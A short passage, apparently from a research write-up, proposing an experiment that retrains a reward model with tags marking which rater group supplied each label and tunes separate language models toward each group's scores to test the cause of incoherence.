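Finally, the researchers could retrain the opposed groups' reward model with a tag showing which group supplied each label, then tune a separate language model towards each group's scores. If mixing the two standards without tags caused the incoherence, both new models should be about as coherent as the steady rater's model.
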